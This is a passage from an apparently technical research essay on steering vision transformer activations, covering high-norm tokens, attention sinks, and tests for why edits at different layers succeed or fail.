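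They also moved the outliers onto the patches that contained misleading text. This lowered the success rate of typographic attacks from 50.5% to 7.5%, almost exactly as much as covering the text with its average colour. The edit can target particular patches but not particular features, because an outlier erases whatever else its patch contained. So a middle layer can be very steerable in one sense without being a good place to change one property of an object.

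Adding a steering vector to every token also changes these special tokens. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention. The first kind contributes almost nothing, so a head can attend to it when no update is needed. The second sends roughly the same update to all tokens. Setting the first kind's contribution to zero does little harm, but replacing it with an ordinary token's contribution disrupts the model. Adding a steering vector to these sinks could have a similar effect, causing side effects unrelated to the steered feature. But a moderate steering vector may barely change a high-norm token, so it's hard to predict which effect is larger. Trained registers don't remove the problem, since the sinks mostly move into them.

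### Separating the explanations

All five explanations can hold at once, because they describe different parts of the same product of derivatives. Token length affects how strongly each block responds, overwriting makes some of the $J$ terms oppose the push, and attention determines which tokens the push reaches. Training shapes all of these. But a particular result can still have several competing explanations. If a late edit has little effect, the push may have been too small relative to the long tokens, the information may have moved to other tokens, or the model may no longer represent the property.

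| Explanations to separate | Test | How to interpret the result |
|---|---|---|
| Token length or a real difference between layers | Scale each push to the length of the token it changes | A difference that disappears came from token length |
| Cancelling within the CLS token or new information from the patches | Swap the CLS token in a middle layer, and replace what later attention brings from the patches with its average over many images | If the swap now changes the answer, the patches had been restoring the old one |
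| Mixed features or an edit that comes too late | After a failed colour swap, measure whether the model's use of shape has changed | A change in shape indicates mixing, and no change at all indicates an edit that came too late |
| Lost information or moved information | Train new probes on the object, background, CLS and register tokens | A property that is readable elsewhere has moved |

The first test should scale edits to the length of the token vectors at each layer. Overwriting by later layers makes early edits look weak, but token vectors are shorter in early layers, so an edit of fixed size looks strong there. In a sweep with one strength for all layers, these effects could cancel out and produce a flat curve, or shift the peak to a layer that isn't special in either respect.

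Isolating the effect of the training objective takes the most compute, because researchers would have to train the same architecture on the same images with different objectives, then repeat the whole sweep on each model. Publicly available CLIP, DINOv2 and supervised models also differ in their training data and often in size, so a difference in their best layers could have several causes.

The effect of the high-norm tokens is much easier to test, because Jiang and colleagues' method moves them without retraining. A researcher could steer the same features at every layer of one OpenCLIP model, first with the high-norm tokens in the image and then with the high norms moved to an extra token that the researcher doesn't steer. If the side effects in the middle and late layers shrank in the second run, the high-norm tokens would be partly responsible for them.
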